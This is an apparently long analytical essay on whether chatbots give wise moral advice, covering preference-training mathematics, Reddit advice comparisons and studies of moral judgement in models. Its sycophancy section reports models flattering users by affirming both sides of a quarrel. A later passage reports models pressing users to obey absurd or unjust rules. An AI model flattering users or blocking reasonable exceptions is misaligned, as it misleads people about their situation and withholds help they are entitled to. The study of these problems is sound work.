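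In half the dilemmas, the two outlooks conflict because a harmful act would produce the better outcome. In the other half, the harm would achieve less, so both outlooks reject it. In the usual version of the method, the score for consequence-based thinking, *U*, is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the outlooks agree minus the share they reject when the outlooks conflict. The score for rule-based thinking, *D*, is the share they reject when the outlooks conflict, divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects nine out of ten harmful acts when the outlooks agree and four out of ten when they conflict has a *U* of 0.5 and a *D* of 0.8. The two scores can change separately, which a simple count of answers would not show.

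The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. By convention, researchers call 0.5 a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Rule-based score | Consequence-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, just after the conversations: rule model against consequence model | 0.90 higher | 0.98 lower |
| Experiment 1, two weeks later: the same groups | 0.53 higher | 0.73 lower |
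| Experiment 2: rule model against no model | 0.77 higher | 0.75 lower |
| Experiment 2: consequence model against no model | no significant difference | 0.67 higher |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalised the models' principles and that the effect faded only slightly. That seems too strong, since within two weeks the gap between the groups shrank by about two-fifths on the rule-based score and a quarter on the consequence-based score. The participants also judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may only have remembered the conclusions they had reached with the model.

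To look for effects beyond the dilemmas, Lyu and colleagues asked participants in the second experiment to rate 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. They estimated that the rule model, by strengthening rule-based thinking, made people less willing to vote for each of the 11. They found no such indirect effect for the consequence model. These estimates are less secure than the differences in the table, because the researchers could randomly assign people to models but not to moral outlooks.

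The results complicate the advice to heed a machine without deferring to it. The participants discussed the reasons and made the final decision themselves, much as Tsai and Ku recommend, but the model's outlook still influenced them. An adviser that only asked questions could have a similar influence through its choice of questions, though the experiments didn't test this. The experiments also used models instructed to argue for one moral theory, so an ordinary chatbot might have less influence.

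But a change in outlook is not the same as a loss of judgement, since a higher score on either scale could mean that someone had grasped a good argument or fallen for a bad one. The dilemmas also fix the facts and the options, whereas the daughter has to find out how serious the falls were and might think of a plan nobody has offered her.

Neither these experiments nor the classroom examples measured whether anyone's practical judgement got better or worse over years. To test Eisikovits and Feldman's prediction, researchers would have to follow people who regularly defer to chatbots, people who use them to test their own reasoning, and people who don't use them at all. The researchers would then give everyone an unfamiliar case to judge without help, and would need a way to tell who had judged it well.

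## Whether current models in fact give the majority's answer

The objection's first premise is that a model's advice tracks what most people in its data think. Those people might be the writers of the pretraining text or the raters, and neither group matches any country's public. The advice could also follow the developer's policy or the user's wishes, and so might not track any majority. The mathematics of training shows how some of these things could happen. Researchers have compared models' answers with the judgements of large online forums to find out what does happen.

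### What pretraining learns

Pretraining works something like a poll, but it counts text rather than people. Suppose 100 people have written online about whether to give up work to care for an ageing parent. Sixty think it is a mistake and have written one post each, while the other 40 think it is right and have written three each. Most writers are against resigning, but 120 of the 180 posts are in favour. A model that gave each answer as often as it appears in the posts would recommend resigning twice as often as staying.

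The split also changes with the prompt, because a pretrained model has learned many distributions of opinion and the wording helps determine which one the answer reflects. If the daughter writes that she is at the end of her tether with Dad, her message resembles posts on a carers' forum, and the likely continuations resemble the replies people get there. If she asks what it would cost her to leave a pension scheme at forty-eight, the likely continuations resemble financial writing.

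### How a narrow majority becomes near unanimity

Once raters have compared pairs of replies, the developer usually fits a reward model, a program that gives every reply a score, so that the scores predict which reply raters will prefer. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))],

where *r* is the score and exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If 60 of 100 raters prefer reply A, the scores fit best when A's is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. At this point the reward model still reflects how close the vote was, since a narrower majority would produce a smaller gap.

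Next, the developer adjusts the language model so that it produces replies with high scores, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the probabilities the model started with. The weight of this penalty is usually written β. At the best balance between score and penalty,

share of A / share of B = (starting share of A / starting share of B) × exp(gap in scores / β).

If the model started out equally likely to give either reply and β is 1, the ratio is exp(0.405), or 1.5, so the model gives reply A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the ratio is exp(4.05), or about 58, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically choose a weight between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, even a vote of 51 to 49 becomes nearly unanimous:

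| Raters who prefer A | A's share when β = 1 | A's share when β = 0.1 | A's share when β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

With no penalty at all, as the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, the reply with the highest score takes everything.

The starting shares can outweigh the raters' preference. If the model originally gave A only 5% of the time, a 60–40 preference with a penalty weight of 0.1 would raise A to about 75%. If it started at 1%, A would reach only 37%, and the model would still usually give the reply that most raters rejected. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a reply that had no chance of appearing before this stage has none afterwards, however much the raters would have liked it.

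This sharpening has an effect similar to sampling at a low temperature, but it acts on whole replies, so a minority's advice can't become the most likely reply merely because it has the most common first word. Sharpening can also be useful when raters make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If 40 of the 100 raters chose the worse reply because they were tired, the model should learn to avoid that reply rather than produce it 40% of the time. But if those 40 had looked after a parent and knew something the others did not, sharpening would remove what they knew from the model's advice.

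Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so that a developer can preserve variety without letting the model drift further from its starting point. At one setting, if we ignore the starting shares, the model's answers match the raters' split exactly. In their experiments, the method worked best between that setting and the usual one, because quality fell when they pushed variety too far.

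The figures in the table describe where training would end if it reached its mathematical optimum, which it may not. They also describe which replies raters prefer, and this can differ from what raters think someone should do. Raters who all think the daughter should resign might still prefer a reply that tells her to wait, because it is kinder or better organised. Preference training could then lead the model to recommend waiting almost every time, even though no rater agreed with that advice.

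### When the majority's first choice loses

Raters' circumstances affect their choices, but the reward model sees only the conversation and the replies. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the poorer students. Similarly, raters who have never looked after anyone might mark down a reply to the daughter for including a long paragraph on how to get her father's needs assessed.

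The majority's preferred reply wins in that example, but it may not when there are three or more possible replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins across all two-way comparisons.

Suppose 100 raters rank three recommendations for the daughter: resign now, take two weeks' leave before deciding, or carry on as she is. Fifty-one put resigning first, leave second and carrying on last. The other 49 put leave first, carrying on second and resigning last.

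| | Votes against resigning | Votes against leave | Votes against carrying on | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resign | – | 51 | 51 | 102 |
| Take leave | 49 | – | 100 | 149 |
| Carry on | 49 | 0 | – | 49 |

Resigning is the first choice of most raters and beats each alternative by 51 to 49. But taking leave easily wins the Borda count, because everybody prefers it to carrying on. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes scores taking leave about 0.71 higher than resigning. If the model being trained starts out recommending each option equally often, and the penalty weight is 0.1, it would end up recommending leave about 99.9% of the time.

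The result also depends on which replies the raters see. Without "carry on", resigning would have won by 51 to 49. Adding that option reverses the outcome even though no rater puts it first, so whoever chooses the replies can influence which one wins. Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 51 who favour resigning pretended to think leave was the worst option, resigning would win with 102 points against 100 for carrying on and 98 for leave. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to do this kind of thing.

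The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal attention to every pair of replies, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. The last assumption matters because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows, a simpler kind of reward model that adds up weighted features of a reply can rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reply that the theorem doesn't fit the way developers usually collect data, because only one rater judges each pair. They prove that with data collected this way, the reward model gives the highest score to a reply that wins all its recorded comparisons. But a single rater's choice is weak evidence of what most raters think. Suppose a different rater, chosen at random, judged each of the three pairs in the daughter's case. Resigning would win both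 its comparisons only 26% of the time (0.51 × 0.51), whereas leave would win both 49% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, each option would win one comparison and lose one. The guarantee therefore applies to the majority in the records, which may differ from the majority of raters.

When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their votes with the majority's verdict before training, which would put resigning first. A developer who wanted the model's answers to reflect how opinion is divided would need a different method. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that no method can both represent groups in proportion to their size and always choose an option that beats every other in two-way votes.

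The Borda winner, two weeks' leave, may well be the best plan for the daughter, and a second choice that everyone can accept is often sensible. But a critic would be wrong to call this advice the majority's opinion, because most of these raters would have told her to resign.

### Advice about relationships

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between models' advice and a community's. It uses posts from October 2025 to January 2026 on r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe problems with partners and relatives, and strangers vote on one another's replies. Van Nuenen kept the 11,565 posts that had at least one reply of reasonable length with a score of five or more. For each post, he compared the highest-scoring such reply with the advice of four small or low-cost models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano,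 Mistral's Ministral 8B and a version of DeepSeek V3. Each model received only the text of the post, with no instructions about how to respond.

Van Nuenen measured the advice by counting words and phrases that suggest leaving, such as "break up", "divorce" and "walk away", and those that suggest staying, such as "stay", "communicate" and "couples therapy". A reply's leave score is the first count divided by the total, so a reply that uses only the language of leaving scores 1. He also identified 153 posts on which the community largely agreed, meaning that at least 70% of the qualifying comments used the language of leaving. Many of these posts described controlling partners, infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

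| Source of advice | Leave score, all posts | Leave score, 153 posts with strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Top comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

In one case, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had begun timing her trips to the grocery shop. The top comment called this controlling behaviour, told her she did not need his permission to live her life, and advised her to make an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano replied that it was understandable to feel frustrated, and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

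Van Nuenen argues that the models recognise harm but don't give people permission to act on it. The models used terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did. But the commenters used about five phrases that authorised action, such as "you can leave", for every phrase that only offered sympathy or said what the person deserved, while the models used about one for every four. The models also used two to five times as many words from therapy, even on practical subjects. Commenters on a post about splitting the rent with a partner who earned more suggested dividing it in proportion to income, while a model wrote about honouring one's boundaries around financial security.

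One possible explanation is that the models were unsure whether the posts described harm. Van Nuenen checked this by having the four models sort all the posts into categories. On the 891 posts that all four placed in a category involving harm, their average leave score was only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the community. On posts that none of them placed in such a category, the models' average was 0.28.

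Van Nuenen concludes that the models cap how directive they will be, however clear the situation is, but his figures suggest something less rigid. From all posts to the 153 posts, the leave score of the top comments rose by half, and the models' scores rose by 40% to 70%. The models' scores therefore rose by a similar proportion to the community's, but from a much lower starting point. Some of the community's rise was inevitable, because he chose the 153 posts for the amount of leaving language in their comments.

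Counting words is a crude way to measure advice. "Leave, and communicate only through a lawyer" contains one word from each list, though it clearly advises leaving. To check the lists, van Nuenen had two people compare 50 pairs of human and model replies. When both saw a difference, they almost always agreed on which reply was more certain, more in favour of leaving or more therapeutic. This supports the direction of his results but not the exact size of the gaps.

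### What the models can say when asked

Van Nuenen then took 500 posts and told the models to respond as a commenter on the forum would. This instruction closed 38% of the gap in recommendations to leave and 48% of the gap in hedging. DeepSeek began giving advice such as "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano kept telling people that it understood how they felt. But the gap in permission to act widened by 77%, because the models offered even more sympathy.

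The test separates what a model has learned from what it does by default. At least some of the models had learned how this community gives advice and could imitate part of it when told to. Their default advice was different, so ignorance of the community's view can't explain the whole gap. Van Nuenen thinks safety training is a plausible cause, but he says his study can't separate its effect from that of the choice of training text or general training to act as an assistant. He also notes that the models' small size may have contributed, and that he tested no Anthropic models.

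The results count against the idea that models simply repeat the majority's answer, but only for the majority on this forum. The forum represents a particular part of American online life rather than the general public, and its voting system rewards confident replies, so the top comment is probably more extreme than what a friend or relative would say. Van Nuenen chose the forum because its strong and consistent norms make differences easier to measure. Most adults might well prefer the models' advice on some of these posts.

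The forum isn't a standard of wisdom either. Its members hear one side of the story and rarely learn how their advice turned out. Telling someone to leave may assume that she has money and somewhere to go. The community also agreed most readily on posts that fitted a familiar pattern. Controlling behaviour made up 28% of the 153 posts but 8% of the whole collection, while family conflicts and cultural differences were much rarer among the 153 than in the collection. Van Nuenen describes the models as having craft without phronesis, or practical wisdom. That may be true in the case of the woman whose husband timed her shopping, but a low leave score can't show it, because a practically wise adviser would sometimes tell people to stay.

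### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

Another Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole?", gives verdicts rather than advice. People describe a conflict, and others say whether the writer, the other party, both or neither was at fault. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 of these posts to seven models, including GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Llama 2. Developers have since released much stronger models, but the study shows that models trained in broadly similar ways can reach very different verdicts.

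The forum's official verdict, taken from the highest-scoring comment, blamed only the other party in 76% of cases. GPT-4 did so in 75%, Claude Haiku in 87% and Llama 2 in only 1%. Although GPT-4's total was close to the forum's, its agreement with the forum on individual cases was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. No other model did better, and the models mostly agreed even less with one another. Yet when GPT-4 and Claude Haiku judged the same posts again, their agreement with their own earlier verdicts was 0.85 and 0.89. If each model were giving the majority opinion of the same public, their verdicts should have been much closer to one another.

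The seven models' judgements were closer to the forum's when taken as a group. When more models blamed the writer, a larger share of commenters did too. A group of models can therefore resemble a crowd of people even when the individual models don't, but the daughter normally consults only one model.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used more recent posts from the same forum, written in the second half of 2024, and kept every verdict instead of only the winning one. They asked ten models about 1,618 conflicts, questioning each model about a conflict as many times as people had judged it. They then compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with how often the model did.

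The models matched people closely when at least 90% of people agreed. When opinion was almost evenly divided, the average difference for OpenAI's models was 34 percentage points, and even the models that did best often settled on one verdict. This is roughly what we would expect from the mathematics of preference training. If 95% of people approve of an act and a model always approves, the difference is five points. If 55% approve and the model always approves, the difference is 45 points, although the model has given the majority's answer both times. The models' failure to reproduce disagreement is therefore compatible with the objection's premise that they give the majority's answer. But a model that settled on the minority's verdict would also fail to reproduce disagreement, and we can't tell from the size of the difference which verdict a model settled on.

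The models gave the community's most common reasons far more often than the community did. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons from both groups into 60 values, such as honesty and care. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both groups, but the top ten made up 82% of the values the models mentioned and only 35% of those people mentioned. Autonomy was first on both lists, at 22% for the models and 5.5% for people.

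In many conversations, models give no verdict to compare with the majority's. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, wrote 23 questions based on divisive posts from the forum and used GPT-4.1 Mini to produce 690 similar ones, each ending with a request for a judgement. None of the four models they tested refused to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, but GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Llama more often discussed the situation without saying who was wrong.

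### When the answer depends on who is asking

If both parties to a quarrel describe it accurately, the majority's opinion will be the same whichever party's description people hear. A sycophantic model, which tends to agree with or flatter its user, will not give both parties the same answer. Cheng and colleagues built the ELEPHANT benchmark in 2025 to measure this behaviour. According to van Nuenen's summary of their results, models tend to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models affirmed conflicting perspectives in nearly half of the cases from "Am I the Asshole?" when given opposing versions of them.

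If the daughter asks whether she is wrong to expect her brother to take the weekends, and he asks whether he is wrong to refuse, a chatbot that supports both of them contradicts the majority at least once, unless most people think neither is at fault. If most people blamed exactly one side in every quarrel, and both sides asked equally often, a chatbot that supported both sides in nearly half of quarrels would contradict the majority in nearly a quarter of its answers, even if it agreed with the majority in every other quarrel.

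Preference training may encourage models to agree with whoever is asking. Raters who imagine being the user may prefer replies that take the user's side, and if most raters did, the model would learn to take that side. It would then give the kind of reply most raters find pleasant, even when most of the public would think the user is wrong.

But a model can express sympathy for someone without endorsing her plan. In van Nuenen's study, the models offered validation and empathy at more than 100 times the commenters' rate, yet were less likely than the commenters to tell people to leave. GPT-4.1-nano and Ministral also urged people to consider the partner's point of view at least ten times as often as the commenters did. If the daughter wrote that she had decided to resign, a model like these might tell her that her feelings were valid and then suggest a family meeting.

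### How the developer's choices show

A developer chooses the replies that raters compare, their instructions, the penalty weight and any written principles. When a method uses principles to judge replies, the principles can replace the raters as voters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* analyses this kind of training, in which one principle might favour the more helpful reply and another the less toxic one. The majority vote among the principles may differ from the majority view among the public.

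The differences between models suggest that such choices matter. DeepSeek's leave score was nearly twice that of GPT-4.1-nano on the same posts, and Llama 2 blamed most of the people whom GPT-4 cleared. But these comparisons can't show which choice was responsible, since the models also differ in size and training text. They also don't show that the developers intended the results. Meta is very unlikely to have wanted Llama 2 to find fault with about 84% of the people who wrote in.

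In the earlier studies that Sachdeva and van Nuenen review, models usually came out as liberal or libertarian on political questionnaires, and other work suggests that they reflect their creators' ideology. Questionnaires are a weak guide to the advice models give, however, because their answers can change with the wording or format of the question. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which models favoured inaction and answered "no" more often than "yes". A model with this bias might answer "no" both when the daughter asks whether she should resign and when she asks whether she should stay.

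*The Impossibility of Neutral Wisdom*, by Joshua-Paul Rebelo for AI and Faith, argues that chatbots present one tradition, which he describes as secular, liberal and therapeutic, as common sense. In his view, a chatbot that treats the choice between career and family as a matter of personal preference has already put autonomy above obligation. Rebelo offers no data, and he has an interest in this conclusion because he founded a Christian AI assistant. The therapy words in van Nuenen's study and the prominence of autonomy in Russo and colleagues' study give him some support. But autonomy was also the value the human commenters mentioned most, so the models may have exaggerated the forum's outlook instead of replacing it with their developers'.

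### Public, raters, developer or user

Models' advice is most likely to match public opinion when nearly everybody agrees. If the daughter asks whether it's all right to lie to her father about what his doctor said, most people would probably tell her not to, and so would most models. This agreement is weak evidence that the models are only copying the majority, because a wise adviser would usually give the same answer. Supporting the objection requires cases in which most people are wrong, and forum votes can't identify those cases.

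People disagree more about whether she should resign, and the later stages of training have more influence on that answer. The raters' preferences can turn a slightly more popular view into the standard answer, or favour a compromise that few people would have put first. The developer's policy probably most affects the manner of the reply, such as whether it gives a verdict and how firmly it tells her to act. Van Nuenen's 153 posts show that this can matter even when a community is nearly unanimous. The user's own view has most influence when she describes a quarrel and makes clear which side she is on.

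The first premise of the objection therefore fits Delphi well but is too simple as a description of chatbots. Critics can't infer from a survey what a chatbot will say, and its mistakes won't always be the public's. Its advice may still be unwise, because a reply that follows the raters' taste, a company's caution or the daughter's own hopes may be further from good judgement than the majority's answer would have been.

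The daughter can check for one of these influences herself by opening a new conversation and describing the situation as her brother would, with the same facts but his complaints instead of hers. If the chatbot says he has done enough, its earlier support for her was very weak evidence that she was right.

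## Whether patterns learned from text can fit a particular case

Even an adviser that neither flatters nor follows the majority can give the daughter advice that suits most people in her position but not her. Perhaps most old men who refuse help want to be left alone, but her father refuses it because he is afraid of being a burden. Advice to respect his wishes would then be wrong for him, though it would suit most of the others. Practical wisdom has to grasp such particulars, and a system trained on other people's cases may not notice the one that changes the answer.

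### Truths that fit together and truths that conflict

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz gives a reason to expect difficulty. He responds to remarks by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which Queloz finds the hope that models can use the connections between truths to fill gaps in their training data and correct mistakes in it.

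Truths are systematic when they form a consistent and coherent whole. "Paris is west of Prague" and "Prague is east of Paris" are systematic truths. A model trained on text containing the first but not the second could infer the second. If the text also contained "Prague is west of Paris", the contradiction would show that one of the sources was mistaken.

A woman whose father has fallen and refuses a carer may think both that she should respect his refusal and that she should not leave him to fall again. Both claims may be true, even if she can't act on both. The conflict doesn't show that either is mistaken, and neither helps her work out the other. If she arranges a carer against his wishes, it doesn't become false that she should respect his refusal. Queloz says that this claim survives as regret and may lead her to apologise or make amends.

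This picture comes from value pluralism, which Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams defended. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, that some conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. People can still have good reasons to put safety before independence, but those reasons depend on the situation and may not apply in the next one. A model that has never met a case like the daughter's therefore has less to build on than it has with an unfamiliar pair of cities. Queloz adds that current training mostly rewards replies that are consistent in themselves. Writing such a reply is different from using the consistency of the facts to reach an answer.

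Anyone who thinks there is really only one value, as utilitarians do, will reject the premise. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that models have this problem but attributes it to the way engineers build them, which it claims would cause trouble in any subject. On that account, a better design could help with the daughter's question as much as with geography, but if Queloz is right, it would help less with her question because the subject itself lacks the structure.

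### Who has to do the deliberating

Queloz also concludes that people must do more of the deliberating themselves. He distinguishes two meanings of the question "What should I do?" The first is which course the relevant considerations favour, and anybody could answer that about the daughter. The second is whether to act on that answer, which she must decide once she has heard it. In his example, someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting has carefully considered everything on both sides. He still has to settle which considerations matter more to him, and may discover something about himself by doing so.

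Even if the daughter always obeyed a reliable machine, she would still face this second question. She would have to decide whether to do what it recommended now or later, and how. Queloz grants that she would face such questions even if all truths about value fitted together, but he argues that conflicts between values give her more of them to answer.

He accepts that models can help with the first question. He describes Kaleido, a model that takes a short description of a situation, generates a hundred considerations, and keeps the relevant ones. Its makers used GPT-4 to produce the training data, starting from situations that people had typed into the Delphi website. Given the daughter's situation, it might list her father's independence, his safety, her income and fairness between siblings. She might not have thought of the last one. Kaleido scores each consideration for relevance, but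 the score mainly reflects how likely GPT-4 would be to mention it in such a situation. She can't learn from the score how much fairness should count between her and this particular brother.

The conclusion about deliberation limits what the daughter can hand over to her aunt as much as to a chatbot, but either could still give excellent advice. The claim about gaps in the data, by contrast, bears on whether a chatbot's advice will be any good.

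### Wise people also learn from cases

But the aunt has no system to rely on either. If truths about what to do don't form a system, nobody can derive the daughter's answer from them, and wise people must manage in some other way. The obvious way is to compare a new case with old ones, which is largely what we mean by experience. A nurse who has worked with old people for thirty years may have known a few hundred families well. A model has read about far more. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies moral competence in AI, says that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding from learning to predict text.

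This reply is strong, and it is compatible with Queloz's view, since he claims only that truths about value are partly unsystematic. Even a pluralist can usually accept that good advice for one case is also good advice for another that is alike in every respect that matters. A model could therefore fill many gaps by using the resemblance between cases, without any theory of how values fit together.

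To apply past cases to a new one, a model would have to know which similarities matter. These are harder to identify in a lived case than in a described one, because the writer has already picked out the important facts. A man who writes online that his mother refused help because she was afraid of being a burden may have taken her at her word for a year before he realised this, but his readers learn it in the first line. Accounts like his can teach a model what to do about such a fear. They teach less about how to recognise it in someone who says he is fine, unless the writer also explains how he came to realise it.

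### Finding the relevant facts in a description

Most tests of models share this feature of written cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios. In a ready-made version of the daughter's case, the model would be told that her father refuses help because he fears burdening her. In a less tidy version, he would remark that he has been enough trouble to everybody while talking about the broken boiler and the train times.

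Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried both sorts. They divided moral competence into five tasks: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why each matters, reaching an overall judgement, and saying what further information would help. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, all of which their developers have since replaced with stronger models.

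In the first experiment, the models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 scenarios from published research. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios based on unpublished stories. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language from the stories, and they wanted respondents to find the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers. In this experiment, 586 people compared the answers.

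The figures below show the chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to an ordinary person's, calculated from the researchers' estimates. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Picking out features: ready-made | Picking out features: new | Weighing features: ready-made | Weighing features: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – | 57% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – | 56% | – |
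| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% | – | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

On the ready-made scenarios, no model did significantly worse than ordinary people on any task. On the new ones, the models struggled mostly with the first step, picking out what mattered. Three of the six did worse than people at this, and two of those also did worse at weighing what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly ahead of people to clearly behind them. No model differed significantly from people in the second experiment at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

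Kilov and colleagues conclude that ready-made scenarios make models look better than they are, because the hardest part of the task has already been done. This is plausible, but more changed between the experiments than the amount of irrelevant detail. The published scenarios might have been in the models' training data, while the new ones could not have been. Most judges lived in the United States or Canada in the first experiment and in the United Kingdom in the second. GPT-4o, which did reasonably well in the second experiment, had also rewritten the scenarios used in that experiment.

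The human answers were also better than a typical person's. For each scenario, the researchers chose the best of several human answers, partly for naming substantive moral features, but used each model's first answer. This made both experiments harder for the models, so it doesn't explain why the results changed between them. Because of it, though, "worse than ordinary people" overstates the result. The philosophers did no better than the ordinary people on any of the five tasks. Either their training gave them no advantage on everyday problems, or the judges, who were also members of the public, could not recognize it.

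Three of the models did about as well as people even on the new scenarios. That counts against the claim that a system trained on text must miss the relevant detail, though it doesn't show that these models would reliably find it.

### Newer models

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026) reports better results for eight contemporary models. The researchers asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then added different kinds of irrelevant information and asked again. The number of features listed often changed, but their meaning stayed much the same. The researchers did not need to decide which list was correct, because irrelevant information should not change a competent answer.

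However, a model can pass this test even if it misses an important feature of the case. If it overlooked the father's remark about being enough trouble, in both the short version and the long one, its two lists would still match. The results suggest that clutter distracts these models less than one might have feared from the earlier experiments, but they don't show that the models find the right features.

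Lazar, who helped to run the earlier experiments, now thinks that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He invites readers to put their own dilemmas to one of them with its reasoning mode on, and expects it to give a more sensible answer than most people would. His change of mind carries some weight because he knows the field well. But people who type out a dilemma have already chosen which details to mention, and a philosopher probably chooses them better than an exhausted daughter.

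Developers train models to follow rules, and Lazar and his colleagues argue that the models then press users to comply with rules, even absurd or unjust ones. Suppose the daughter's employer demands a doctor's letter before granting leave, and the surgery takes six weeks to write one. A chatbot with this habit might tell her to wait for the letter when it should help her ask for an exception. Such a chatbot would lack what Aquinas called *gnome*, the ability to judge well where ordinary rules fail.

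### How far a change of context moves the answer

Once a model has noticed a detail, its answer still has to change by the right amount. Sauter and Schirmer measured how much answers change in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026). They tested 22 models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the newest.

They used 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then varied the description in up to three ways. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule ("to prevent greater loss of life"), described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, such as family. Each model answered every version 60 times, with different wordings and with the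 options in both orders. The measure is a subtraction:

shift = P(breaks the rule, changed version) − P(breaks the rule, original version).

If 12 of a model's 60 answers about strangers (20%) were to kill the leader, compared with 18 of 60 about its user's family (30%), the shift would be 10 percentage points.

On the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all became more willing to break it when the context changed, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Initially strict models shifted about as much as the others. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer open models, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek, shifted more.

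Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People moved most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the benefit was spelled out (8.3). On average, the models showed the opposite order. A model that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas did not necessarily react to changes more as they did. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but vivid suffering tended to move it in the same cases as it moved people, with a correlation of 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 50% of the originals, but its correlation was 0.20.

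These results show that models don't apply a rule the same way in all circumstances. It is less clear that the models show good judgement, and people's reactions aren't a standard of wisdom to judge them by. Two of the three changes mostly add emphasis, since anyone who reads that a gang has taken hostages can guess that they are terrified. A wise adviser might change their advice very little on hearing about the hostages' screams. Learning that the hostages are the user's own children adds a new fact, but on average the models responded least to this kind of change.

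As Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge, the study also lacked a comparison with changes that should make no difference, so some of the movement may be a reaction to added words, whatever their content. A shift of 10 points would often leave the same answer more likely, but the daughter needs an adviser whose recommendation changes completely when one fact changes.

The researchers also adjusted the sensitivity of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, directly. They recorded its internal activity as it read each dilemma with and without the added context, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to the model's activity made it react more strongly to context, and subtracting it made it react less. The adjustment lowered its scores on tests of general ability by one to three points. The researchers suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. But such an adjustment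 makes a model react more to every detail of a certain kind, so it wouldn't teach the model that the father's remark matters more than the boiler.

### What the daughter never wrote down

Even a perfect reading of the daughter's message would not reveal whether her father likes his own company or is afraid that she will lose her pension because of him.

Suppose 1,000 daughters send a chatbot the same message about their fathers. In 700 cases the father wants to be left alone, and in 300 he is afraid of being a burden. If the two kinds of father need different advice, a chatbot that gives everyone the same recommendation can be right for at most 700 of them. More training could teach the chatbot how common each kind is, but it still couldn't tell from the message which kind of father a particular daughter has.

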